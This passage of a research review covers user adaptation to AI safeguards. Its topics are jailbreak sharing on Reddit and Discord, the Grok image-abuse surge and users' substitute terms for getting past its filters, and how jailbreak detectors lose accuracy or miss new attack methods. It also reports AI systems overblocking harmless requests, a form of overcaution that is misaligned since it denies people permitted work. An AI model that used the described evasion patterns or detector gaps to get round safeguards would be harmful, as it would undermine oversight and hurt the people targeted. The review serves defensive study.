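Harmless users can also outnumber harmful ones among those who reword blocked requests, even if harmful users are more likely to reword. Suppose a safeguard blocks requests from 2% of 10,000 harmless users and 75% of 100 harmful ones. If 40% of the blocked harmless users and 80% of the blocked harmful users reword their requests, 80 harmless users and 60 harmful ones will have done so. A rule that closed accounts for rewording would then punish more harmless users than harmful ones.

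Overblocking makes this worse by giving harmless users a reason to learn workarounds. Nahar and colleagues based their higher refusal rate on a benchmark in which one model fully refused 23.4% of harmless prompts. Few products refuse that often, but Claude Fable 5 also blocks some harmless work, and the people affected can learn to reword their requests. People with harmful aims can then copy their phrasings. Blocking harmless requests may therefore eventually let more harmful ones through, although none of these studies has measured that effect.

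### Following the same people over months

The best data on individuals over time come from *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), which followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot for up to six months in 2024. The study excluded anyone who had used the chatbot in the preceding three months, so that most of the sample would be new users, and compared the first and last quarters of each person's active days.

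Individual users barely changed their habits. Their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, measured by sentence length, and the share of conversations in which they completed a task rose by at most 2%. Changes across all users were about three times as large, mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. The most active users also already differed from the others in their earliest conversations, so their habits probably did not come from long practice.

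This seems to conflict with the image experiment, in which people adapted within 25 minutes, but those participants had a precise goal, a score to improve and a bonus to win. Most Copilot users had none of these, and people have less reason to change their wording after an ordinary answer than after a refusal. Hicke and Tomlinson also measured broad features of use and did not look at refusals. A user could learn one phrase that avoids a refusal without visibly changing average sentence length or choice of topics, and when people change in opposite directions, the changes can cancel out in the average.

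*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) covers a longer period, using 138,000 conversations from participants' own histories between December 2022 and January 2026. Over time, participants brought a wider range of topics to ChatGPT and disclosed more kinds of personal data. The study examined what people discussed, how they related to the system and who steered the conversation, rather than how they responded to refusals. Changes in disclosure still matter for safeguards, because including a personal history may affect how a classifier labels a request.

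WildChat can't reliably show whether individual users learn to phrase requests around refusals, because it links conversations by coded internet address, and people change and share addresses. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat's users most resemble the heaviest users of Copilot. The rates of retrying and escalation in Kireyev's study, which draws heavily on WildChat, may therefore be too high for the general public. Kireyev also warns against applying the estimates to consumer products.

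None of these studies measures whether people who find a phrasing that works after a refusal use it again weeks later. A developer could check this in its own logs by tracking users from their first refusal and recording whether they use the new wording on their first try when they later ask about similar subjects. It would also need to analyze new users separately, because they accounted for much of the change in both the Copilot and Instagram data.

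## How do workarounds spread from one user to another?

Anyone can copy a jailbreak, so a few inventors can change what many users send. During 2023, a typical jailbreak appeared first on Reddit, a site of public forums, or on Discord, a chat service whose groups often require an invitation. It then reached websites that collect prompts, where casual users could find it. Researchers can trace the early spread through dated posts. Use by casual users is harder to study because only developers have full records of what those users send.

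### The first year of jailbreak sharing

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreaks. The platforms' users had mostly decided what counted as a jailbreak, by tagging a prompt as one or posting it in a place devoted to them. As a check, three people labeled 200 of the jailbreaks and 200 of the other prompts. The three agreed almost perfectly with one another, but that doesn't show that the tags were accurate.

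Most accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once. Of the 7,308 accounts that posted prompts, 803 posted at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those posted exactly one. But 28 accounts refined and shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. These 28 were about 3.5% of the accounts that posted jailbreaks, and they supplied roughly 18% of the jailbreaks. The most productive account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days, and its owner quickly moved from attacking GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The first account to post a prompt may not belong to its inventor, who could have shared it earlier somewhere the researchers didn't look.

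Shen and colleagues compared the text of every pair of jailbreaks and grouped similar ones to find prompts that were versions of one another. They call the resulting 131 clusters of prompts "communities". About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts, and these small clusters averaged two accounts and 42 days. The 11 largest averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that when a jailbreak works, people pass it on and write variants, and that the others soon disappear. The average jailbreak was about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary prompt, so writing one could take much more effort than copying it.

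Websites made copying easier still. Fortune (2023) describes an early collector who gathered jailbreaks from Reddit and other forums, let visitors to his site add their own and vote on them, and sent a newsletter to several thousand followers. In the data from Shen and colleagues, a jailbreak reached websites an average of 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord. Reddit and Discord accounted for at least 62% of the jailbreaks shared each month until August 2023, but from September websites accounted for more than 75%. People had begun to offer a jailbreak and a model together as a service, so users didn't even have to copy the prompt.

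Some inventors tried to stop their jailbreaks from spreading. One cluster that began on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Sharing a jailbreak widely lets more people use it but also reveals it to the developer. A jailbreak kept in a private group is used in fewer requests but may work for longer, and a red team that reads only public forums will miss it.

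### How well the shared prompts worked

Shen and colleagues then tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters. They paired each prompt with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and ran each pair five times, making 107,250 attempts per model. The jailbreaks got an answer 68.5% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both models, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

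The averages overstate the harm that jailbreaks added, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without one. It freely discussed topics such as political lobbying and legal opinions. The effect is clearer for questions about illegal activity. GPT-3.5 answered 5% of these without a jailbreak, 52% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

A jailbreak's popularity was only a rough guide to its effectiveness. Of the 55 prompts tested from large clusters, 15 (27%) succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5, compared with 16 of the 129 (12%) from smaller clusters. A developer that tests only the best-known jailbreaks will therefore miss some that work just as well and that anyone could make popular.

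The researchers repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain questions answered | Answered with an average jailbreak | Answered with the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

These prompts worked nearly as well in June as in March, even though many had been public for months. By November most had stopped working, and adding a jailbreak usually made an answer less likely. The November version refused even simple arithmetic when the question came with a known jailbreak, which suggests that OpenAI had started to block the prompts themselves. Small random changes to the wording raised the best success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. A test that reused the original prompts would therefore have shown a much larger improvement in safety than a user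 who altered them slightly would have seen.

### Fewer posts, or posts elsewhere?

The main Reddit forum for jailbreaks, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had about 13,000 members in 2023 and, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb, more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025. Reddit cited its rule against interfering with the normal use of the site. WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* reports that one forum user asked for a sexualized version of a real woman's photo and another supplied it. After WIRED asked about the exchange, Reddit removed it under a different rule against nonconsensual intimate images.

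On the day of the ban, PiunikaWeb reported that displaced users were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralized platforms. The report gave no numbers, and it was too early to show how many people would stay away for good. If most of them did move to Discord, new jailbreaks may now take longer to reach the public, like the cluster that took 142 days to reach Reddit, but they will also be harder for developers to find.

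Jailbreaks had already become a much less common subject on r/ChatGPT, the general forum for ChatGPT users. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025 by subject. Posts about jailbreak prompts or techniques fell from 3.8% of the total in March 2023 to 0.4% in November 2025. The data end before the ban, so it cannot explain the fall.

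People may have been trying fewer jailbreaks, perhaps because better safeguards left fewer that worked. But other subjects also became less common without any sign that people had lost interest in them. Programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6% of posts, and education from 5.1% to 1.2%. Dai and colleagues suggest that these uses had become too ordinary to post about, or that the discussion had moved to specialized forums. Both could also be true of jailbreaks. Membership of the specialized jailbreak forum grew about seventeenfold over roughly the same period, although membership is a poor measure of activity because people who lose interest often don't leave.

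Complaints about censorship or content policy also persisted, making up 5.9% of posts in January 2023 and 5.4% in November 2025, with no statistically clear trend. The fall in jailbreak posts seems to reflect users moving elsewhere and the novelty wearing off more than a collapse in jailbreaking. But the fall is weak evidence either way, because Dai and colleagues excluded removed posts, and moderators may have become quicker to remove jailbreaks. A developer relying on this forum for early warnings would have received fewer of them whether or not the number of jailbreak attempts had changed.

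### Copying in public view

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. Users can reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and both the request and the result appear in the thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, note that making and publishing a sexualized image of a real person used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photo, generating the image in private and posting it elsewhere. On X, one public reply was enough, and anyone reading the thread could learn which request had worked without going to a forum.

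On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). The newspaper used two AI models to look for sexualized images of women and checked some of the results by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group, used a broader definition that included men and children. *Grok Unleashed*, a report by Bouchaud (2026) for the research group AI Forensics, is based on a count of images of people in minimal clothing.

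| Source of the count | Period | Material examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| *The New York Times* | January 1 to 7 | 525,000 images | At least 41% were sexualized images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 images chosen at random | About 65% were sexualized |
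| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | 50,041 conversations with images | About 3% were fulfilled requests for intimate images of real people |

The January estimates are roughly consistent. The newspaper's figure implies 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days, or about 200,000 a day. In a separate 24-hour count, reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexualized images an hour, or about 160,000 a day.

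The figure for children is less certain than some accounts suggest. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found 101 sexualized images of children in a sample and scaled the number up. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The center also used its own definition of a sexualized image, which included swimwear, rather than a legal one.

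It is unclear how much of the surge was due to copying, though the public setting made copying easy. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 95% were replies, nearly all of them to someone else's post. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin studied about 500 posts and found users coaching one another on prompts, the Guardian reported. The publication Indicator noted that people were also exchanging tips on the messaging service Telegram. But none of this evidence shows who saw which request before making their own. Musk's post also drew attention to the feature, and some people may have tried it without imitating anyone's wording.

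At first, most users didn't need a workaround, because Grok carried out very explicit requests. They learned what the model would do and copied requests that worked. A forecast based on traffic from before December 31 would have missed a fourteenfold increase in images within days.

Workarounds became more important once X imposed limits. On January 8 it restricted Grok's image generation on X to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it said it would stop users from asking Grok's X account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in similar garments. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents by Lefkowitz (2026), which identified substitute terms that users had adopted to get past the safeguards.

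Fontana and colleagues' own data all date from after these changes. They collected about two million public conversations by repeatedly sampling Grok's most recent replies, and analyzed the 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image that was still available. A language model flagged 2,643 likely cases of abuse. One person reviewed these and confirmed that in 1,526 of them, a user had requested an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so those images may have been consensual.

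The resulting rate of about 3% is far below the shares from early January, probably in part because of the restrictions. It is unclear how much the restrictions contributed, because the definitions differ too much and Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions. Abuse continued throughout the five weeks they studied, reaching about 6% of image conversations on one day.

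Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved a change to swimwear, the best-known type of request in January. Users may have learned to ask for something else, or they may have kept asking for bikinis while Grok refused. The sample contains only requests that Grok fulfilled, so researchers would need the refused requests as well to tell which happened.

A minority of users accounted for most of the abuse. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. The 170 who appeared more than once made 56% of the requests, and the nine most active made 20%. Closing those nine accounts might have prevented many images, but 669 users appeared only once. Some of them probably made further requests that the sample missed, but the practice had clearly spread well beyond a small group.

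Regulators may be able to obtain records that outside researchers can't. X refused Fontana and colleagues' request for official access to data, so they sampled public replies instead. The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok in early 2026, and in December Vergnolle still described it as a test of whether the EU could enforce its rules. Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, was still issuing updates on its own Grok investigation in October.

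### Is there an arms race?

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) concludes that jailbreak attempts are no more complex than ordinary conversations, and that models have become safer while users' attempts have stayed much the same. The study analyzed a sample of 103,981 conversations from 2.2 million in six collections, two of them from hacking events. It disputes the common account that users respond to stronger safeguards with more sophisticated attacks, which lead developers to strengthen the safeguards again.

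Creo and colleagues measured complexity in 12 ways. Some are simple, such as word count and variety of vocabulary. Others include how much the text can be compressed, how hard it is to read, how well a small language model predicts it, and how much a reader must keep in mind. To compare two groups of messages, they used Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random message from the first group scores higher than a random one from the second, minus the chance that it scores lower. Zero means that neither group tends to score higher.

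Across 36 comparisons, the average delta was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, with a delta of 0.20 between successful jailbreaks and ordinary conversations. This means a random message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from an ordinary conversation about 60% of the time. Complexity also stayed roughly constant over time in WildChat, the only collection with enough dated conversations to show a trend.

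However, Creo and colleagues identified jailbreaks by toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or sexual language, scored by an automated tool. If both the user and the model wrote toxic text, the conversation counted as a successful jailbreak. If only the user did, it counted as an unsuccessful one. All other conversations counted as normal. A polite request that got dangerous instructions out of a model would therefore count as normal, while an insult that the model repeated would count as a successful jailbreak. The result is better evidence about the complexity of toxic conversations than about the workarounds that matter most for safety.

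The shared jailbreaks from 2023 suggest more escalation. Shen and colleagues found that the prompts grew longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updated models. These prompts are weak evidence about typical users, because they are the ones people thought worth publishing, but they are closer to what the arms-race account describes.

The evidence for a ceiling on complexity is also weaker than the title suggests. Creo and colleagues found that none of their measures followed a power law, in which extreme values are relatively common, and took this as a sign of natural limits. But they compared the power law with exponential and lognormal distributions, which have no upper limit either. Extremely complex jailbreaks may still be possible, even if they are rarer than a power law would predict.

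The finding that models became safer rests mainly on one drop in the toxicity of ChatGPT's replies in WildChat, in June 2023 (a delta of −0.217). Toxicity then stayed fairly level, with a small rise in the final month. Creo and colleagues attribute both the drop and the rise to model updates. This is good evidence that one update reduced toxic replies, but not that safety improved steadily. It also doesn't show whether the model gave less help with harmful requests in polite language.

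Even if most jailbreaks are simple, they can still be new. None of the 12 measures records whether a phrasing is new to a safeguard, so two equally simple requests could get the same scores even if the safeguard blocks only one of them. For example, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that in July 2026, researchers at the security company Mindgard found a relatively simple prompt that could get graphic images from both ChatGPT and Grok without explicitly asking for them. Users can keep finding gaps like this without writing more elaborate prompts.

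Average complexity is also a poor measure of what a population of users can do, because most of them can copy. Suppose that 20 of a model's 100,000 users can invent a workaround and another 5,000 copy one from them. The copiers make up 99.6% of those using a workaround, and none of them needed the skill to invent it. If the 20 inventors found a better method, all 5,020 could start using it within days. Measurements of typical users would not detect the new method until people had begun to copy it. Creo and colleagues warn that ordinary users could likewise adopt sophisticated jailbreaks from published research.

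## How fast does a fixed jailbreak detector lose accuracy?

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) found that a jailbreak detector that was never updated went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5% over nine months of 2023, although nobody was trying to beat it. Even a regularly retrained version missed 86% to 90% of the successful attacks that used two methods absent from the study's data. How fast a detector loses accuracy therefore depends mostly on whether jailbreaks change gradually or someone finds a new method.

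### A dated record of jailbreaks

The detector is a safety classifier that labels each prompt as a jailbreak or harmless before the model answers. Measuring how its accuracy changes over time requires dated prompts, but privacy rules prevent outside researchers from seeing developers' logs. Piet and colleagues therefore combined three public sources into a set of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023.

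The harmless requests come from WildChat. To remove hidden jailbreaks, the researchers had the open-weight model Mistral answer each request and used OpenAI's moderation tool to find toxic answers. They then read the 1,200 prompts that produced those answers and found 54 jailbreaks.

About 900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, which Shen and colleagues built to study how jailbreaks spread. Piet and colleagues relabeled it because many entries were unsuitable for training a detector. They discarded 1,036 of the 2,674 distinct prompts as role-play scenarios, mostly long stories meant to draw out explicit content. They checked the rest largely by hand and kept 938 universal jailbreaks, about 35% of the total. Only 72 of these included a harmful request, so they added one to each of the others. A count based on the original labels therefore includes many prompts that people couldn't reuse for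 other requests.

The remaining 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated. They are copies of prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where people uploaded jailbreaks and voted them up or down. The Internet Archive had saved the site's vote counts 188 times, and the researchers used these counts to estimate which of 76 jailbreaks people would have chosen each day.

### Votes as a stand-in for use

The simulation has two kinds of user. Novices want something that works and choose among well-known jailbreaks, so their choices follow total votes. Experienced users follow trends, so theirs follow the rate at which votes are rising. If vᵢ is the number of upvotes minus downvotes for jailbreak i, its weight φᵢ is

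novices: φᵢ = max(vᵢ, 0)

experienced users: φᵢ = max(dvᵢ/dt, 0)

A user picks jailbreak i with probability φᵢ / (φ₁ + … + φₘ), where m is the number of jailbreaks on the site that day. With three invented jailbreaks, the choices look like this:

| Jailbreak | Net votes | Votes gained per day | Novices choosing it | Experienced users choosing it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 1 | 75% | 10% | 42.5% |
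| B | 80 | 6 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| C | 20 | 3 | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |

For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks, each equally likely to come from a novice or an experienced user. On this day they would draw about four copies of A, four of B and two of C. If A then started to lose votes, experienced users would drop it at once, while novices would keep choosing it as long as its vote total stayed positive.

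This is a reasonable guess about behavior, but the researchers had no usage records to check it against. The votes come from people who logged in to a jailbreak site, and the even split between novices and experts is an assumption. The researchers also introduced each jailbreak on the day its votes peaked and ignored earlier votes. The first month's data may therefore be missing some jailbreaks that people were already using, which would make a detector trained on that data look worse in later months.

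### Nine months without an update

Piet and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to detect jailbreaks using the first month of labeled data, then ran it on data from the following months. They compared it with versions retrained every week on either human labels or the detector's own labels. They reported results at low false positive rates because harmless requests greatly outnumber jailbreaks in real use, and even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

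| Jailbreaks caught | 1% false positives, whole period | 0.1% false positives, whole period | 0.1% false positives, last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | – |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, the detector that was never retrained missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period, 14 times as many as the retrained detectors. The share it caught fell from 99.8% at the start to 94.5% in the last month, an average drop of about 0.6 percentage points a month.

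That monthly rate is very uncertain. The 95.8% has a margin of 2 points either way across ten training runs, and the last-month figure comes from a single run. The last month contains roughly 300 simulated jailbreaks and some real ones, so 5.5% is only about 20 misses. The simulated jailbreaks combine the same few dozen texts with different harmful requests, so one or two newly popular texts could account for most of the misses. Repeating the training doesn't show what would have happened if other jailbreaks had become popular.

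The choice of detector mattered more than how long ago it was trained. At a 1% false positive rate, PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta, missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks, while the detector that Piet and colleagues never retrained missed 2.0%.

### Why self-labeling works, and when it stops

In self-labeling, each week's detector labels the prompts that arrive that week. The researchers add these prompts and labels to the training data, treating the labels as correct, and then train the next detector.

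Suppose a detector recognizes any jailbreak within 10 units of its training examples, on some scale of similarity, and popular jailbreaks move away from those examples by 2 units a week. A fixed detector starts to miss them after five weeks. A detector that retrains each week on its own labels keeps recognizing them, because they move only 2 units between retrainings and each retraining extends its range by another 2. But if someone invents a method 30 units away, this detector labels it harmless, trains on that mistake, and becomes more confident in it with each retraining.

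Self-labeling also failed to help under less extreme conditions. When the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-labeling detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly less than the 98.0% without retraining. Updating it every two months reduced this to 96.3%. Detectors retrained on human labels still caught at least 99.7%. When the researchers started with a full month of labels but retrained the detector only on the half of the data with the least certain predictions, it caught 97.8%, which was also no improvement. These were single runs, so the small differences may be due to chance, but a developer can't assume that self-labeling is better than leaving the detector alone.

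The high share of jailbreaks in the data also helped. Jailbreaks make up about 17% of the set, so a 0.1% false positive rate mislabels about 20 harmless requests as jailbreaks, alongside some 3,900 real ones. In WildChat, the researchers found only 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 requests. At that frequency, the same 20 errors would make up about 27% of everything the detector labeled as a jailbreak, and the detector would train on them every week. Piet and colleagues did not test self-labeling with so few jailbreaks.

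The simulated users also kept choosing jailbreaks by votes, whatever the detector blocked. So the experiment can't test whether retraining settles on a stable detector when people respond to each new version, which is possible according to the theory of performative prediction.

### A monitor that checks what a prompt does

To catch new methods, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that tests a prompt's effect instead of its wording. It considers only prompts that have already drawn a harmful answer. A language model separates the reusable part of the prompt from the specific request, which it did correctly in 95% of test cases. The detector then combines the reusable part with ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to Mistral. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the detector labels the prompt a jailbreak. A prompt that works for only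 one purpose tends to produce the same kind of harm every time, so it doesn't get this label.

The researchers tried both detectors on attacks from AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that generate jailbreaks automatically. Neither appears in the 2023 data.

| Successful attacks caught | Behavior monitor | Self-labeling detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

The monitor was worse on familiar attacks. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts. It also needs several extra model calls for each suspicious prompt and can act only after the model has written an answer. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts rather than for automatic retraining, which its false alarms would contaminate.

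Adding the monitor to the self-labeling detector raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. On this data, that means roughly four more jailbreaks caught and 20 more false alarms. The researchers also report that 57% of the jailbreaks the detector missed had gotten a harmful answer, and that the monitor caught 75% of those. These percentages would fit a total of just seven missed prompts, so the monitor's value lies in how it handles new jailbreak methods.

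A developer can also look for new methods across a series of attacks. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares a model's internal representations of incoming attacks with those of known methods. It raises an alarm only if, in three consecutive checks, no single known method explains the last ten prompts. The system detected 46% of unseen sources, and an alternative that used the whole history detected 65%. However, both assume that someone has already separated the attacks from ordinary traffic.

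Watching for changes in overall language is less reliable. In *DriftGuard*, a study of toxic online comments, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that this can miss changes confined to particular kinds of abuse. Updating their classifier on examples it was likely to get wrong raised the share of later toxic comments it caught from 84.5% to 87.8%.

### Why a random split flatters a detector

Piet and colleagues could see the decline because they trained on early data and tested on later data. Many researchers instead mix data from all dates and split it at random into training and test sets. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, to show how much random splitting can inflate results.

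Malware comes in families of closely related variants. A random split usually puts some members of each family in the training data and others in the test, so the detector has already seen a relative of almost everything it must catch. In use, it also meets families that didn't exist when it was trained. Pendlebury and colleagues tested two published detectors both ways, with 2014 as the training period for the split by time. They scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) and recall (the share of malware caught):

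F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | F1, random split | F1, split by time |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

For a fair result, Pendlebury and colleagues require the training data to predate the test data, and harmless and malicious apps to come from the same period. Otherwise, a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones. Their third requirement is a realistic share of malware in the test. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. Its F1 is about 0.77 if 10% of apps are malware and 0.94 if 90% are. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from data in which 86% of the apps were malware.

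To summarize decline in one number, the researchers calculate the area under the curve of monthly scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here f(k) is the score in month k and N is the number of months. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7. Over two years, a deep-learning detector had an AUT of 0.64, DREBIN 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. The deep-learning detector and DREBIN had looked about equally good on a random split. DREBIN was better than the deep-learning detector for the first few months, so the best choice depends on how soon the developer can retrain.

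*JailbreaksOverTime* meets both requirements about dates. Jailbreaks probably make up far too much of its data, which would distort F1 but doesn't distort the share of jailbreaks caught at a fixed false positive rate.

A single split by time can still mislead. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) found that on one Android dataset, every detector tested did much worse in 2016–2017 than in 2017–2018. Decay can also be much slower than in the 2014–2016 apps. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested EMBER, an established malware detector, on samples from June 2023 to December 2024. EMBER's F1 fell only from 0.948 in the earliest quarter of the samples to 0.905 in the latest. Nine months of jailbreaks from one year therefore can't establish a general rate of decay.

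Testing on later data also reveals little about how well a detector handles new attack methods if that data contains none. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested network-attack detectors on later examples of attack types included in their training, and the detectors caught 96% to 99.8% of them. When the researchers left an entire type out of training, the same detectors caught only 18% to 70% of it on average. The self-labeling jailbreak detector likewise did better on later versions of familiar prompts than on the output of AutoDAN and GCG.

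### What the 2023 figures leave out

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to beat it. The jailbreaks in their data changed as people responded to ChatGPT's own safeguards and to one another. Users blocked by a deployed detector would also have reason to change the features it relies on. The rise to 5.5% therefore probably understates how quickly a detector would lose accuracy to adversarial drift, though we can't tell from the study by how much.

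The researchers also excluded attacks spread over several turns and jailbreaks written for a single request. They argue that universal, single-message jailbreaks were the most common kind. But a user who builds up to a harmful request over a conversation may never send a message that looks like one of the 3,900.

The task may also have been too easy because nearly all the harmless requests come from WildChat and nearly all the jailbreaks come from elsewhere, so a detector could partly learn to recognize the source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) shows this problem in 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. A detector trained and tested on a random mixture of them scored 0.996, which is the chance that it rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. When Fomin instead tested on each dataset after training on the others, the score fell to 0.912.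 If the detectors in *JailbreaksOverTime* relied on similar shortcuts, their 99.7% would not carry over to live traffic, where jailbreaks and harmless requests come from the same source.

### Evidence from newer traffic

Nobody appears to have published the same measurement on traffic from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* by Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the Chinese security company Sangfor. It follows a safety classifier that Sangfor deployed on March 30, 2026. By June, the company had identified 15 kinds of threat that required an update.

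Ming and colleagues report the original version's F1 scores on six of these threats, which ranged from 22 for false claims about territory to 84 for role-play jailbreaks, on a scale of 0 to 100. It scored between 77 and 94 on six general safety benchmarks, so those scores gave little indication of the worst gaps. But the researchers chose the six threats because existing classifiers struggled with them, and they don't say how common each was in the traffic. Three of the threats were harmful subjects that the classifier had never learned, rather than new ways of asking. The results show that serious gaps surfaced within about three months, but they don't measure how much overall accuracy fell.

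The original classifier both missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones. It caught only 43% of the harmful requests related to gambling. On role-play prompts, it caught 97% of the harmful ones but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. A developer that tracks only missed jailbreaks would overlook the harmless prompts that were blocked.

Sangfor's automated system wrote new training examples for each threat and retrained the classifier in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's staff. It dealt with 14 of the 15 threats and failed on an attack in a language with little training data. Unlike the self-labeling detector, it needs a person to confirm each new threat before retraining. This confirmation takes about two hours, including preparation. Ming and colleagues kept the step to make it harder for attackers to corrupt the training data.

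*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran a new classifier system on live traffic alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and that the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. This figure doesn't measure decay. It includes any harmful requests the system caught, so the false positive rate was probably no higher than about 0.05%, half the lowest rate in the main results of *JailbreaksOverTime*. The fixed detector in that paper missed about twice as many jailbreaks at a 0.1% false positive rate as at 1%, so aging may matter more at the settings developers use.

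Using several detectors could reduce the damage when one goes out of date. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) found that nearly every jailbreak technique it tested could be detected by at least one safety filter. But a developer would have to run all those filters to get the same protection, and each would add its own false positives. The study also tested only techniques the researchers already knew.

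## What happened when spammers adapted to spam filters?

Spammers learned to get past early filters by disguising suspicious words and padding their messages with harmless ones. Email remained usable because providers kept retraining their filters and began to judge senders as well as wording. Archives going back to 1998 contain messages that spammers changed to beat the filters in use, whereas the 2023 jailbreak data come from people who weren't trying to beat the detector under test.

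### How a naive Bayes filter adds up evidence

A naive Bayes filter learns from messages that people have labeled as spam or legitimate. For each word, it compares how often the word appears in the two kinds of mail. It then scores a new message by adding up the evidence:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall, and the sum runs over the words in the message. Words that are more common in spam raise the score, and words that are more common in legitimate mail lower it. If the logarithms are to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the message is spam.

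Suppose that half of all mail is spam, which makes the first term zero, and that the filter blocks a message when the odds are above 100 to 1, a score of about 6.6. The word frequencies here are invented:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| prescription | 8% | 0.5% | +4 |
| discount | 8% | 1% | +3 |
| click | 20% | 5% | +2 |
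| meeting | 2% | 8% | −2 |
| attached | 5% | 10% | −1 |

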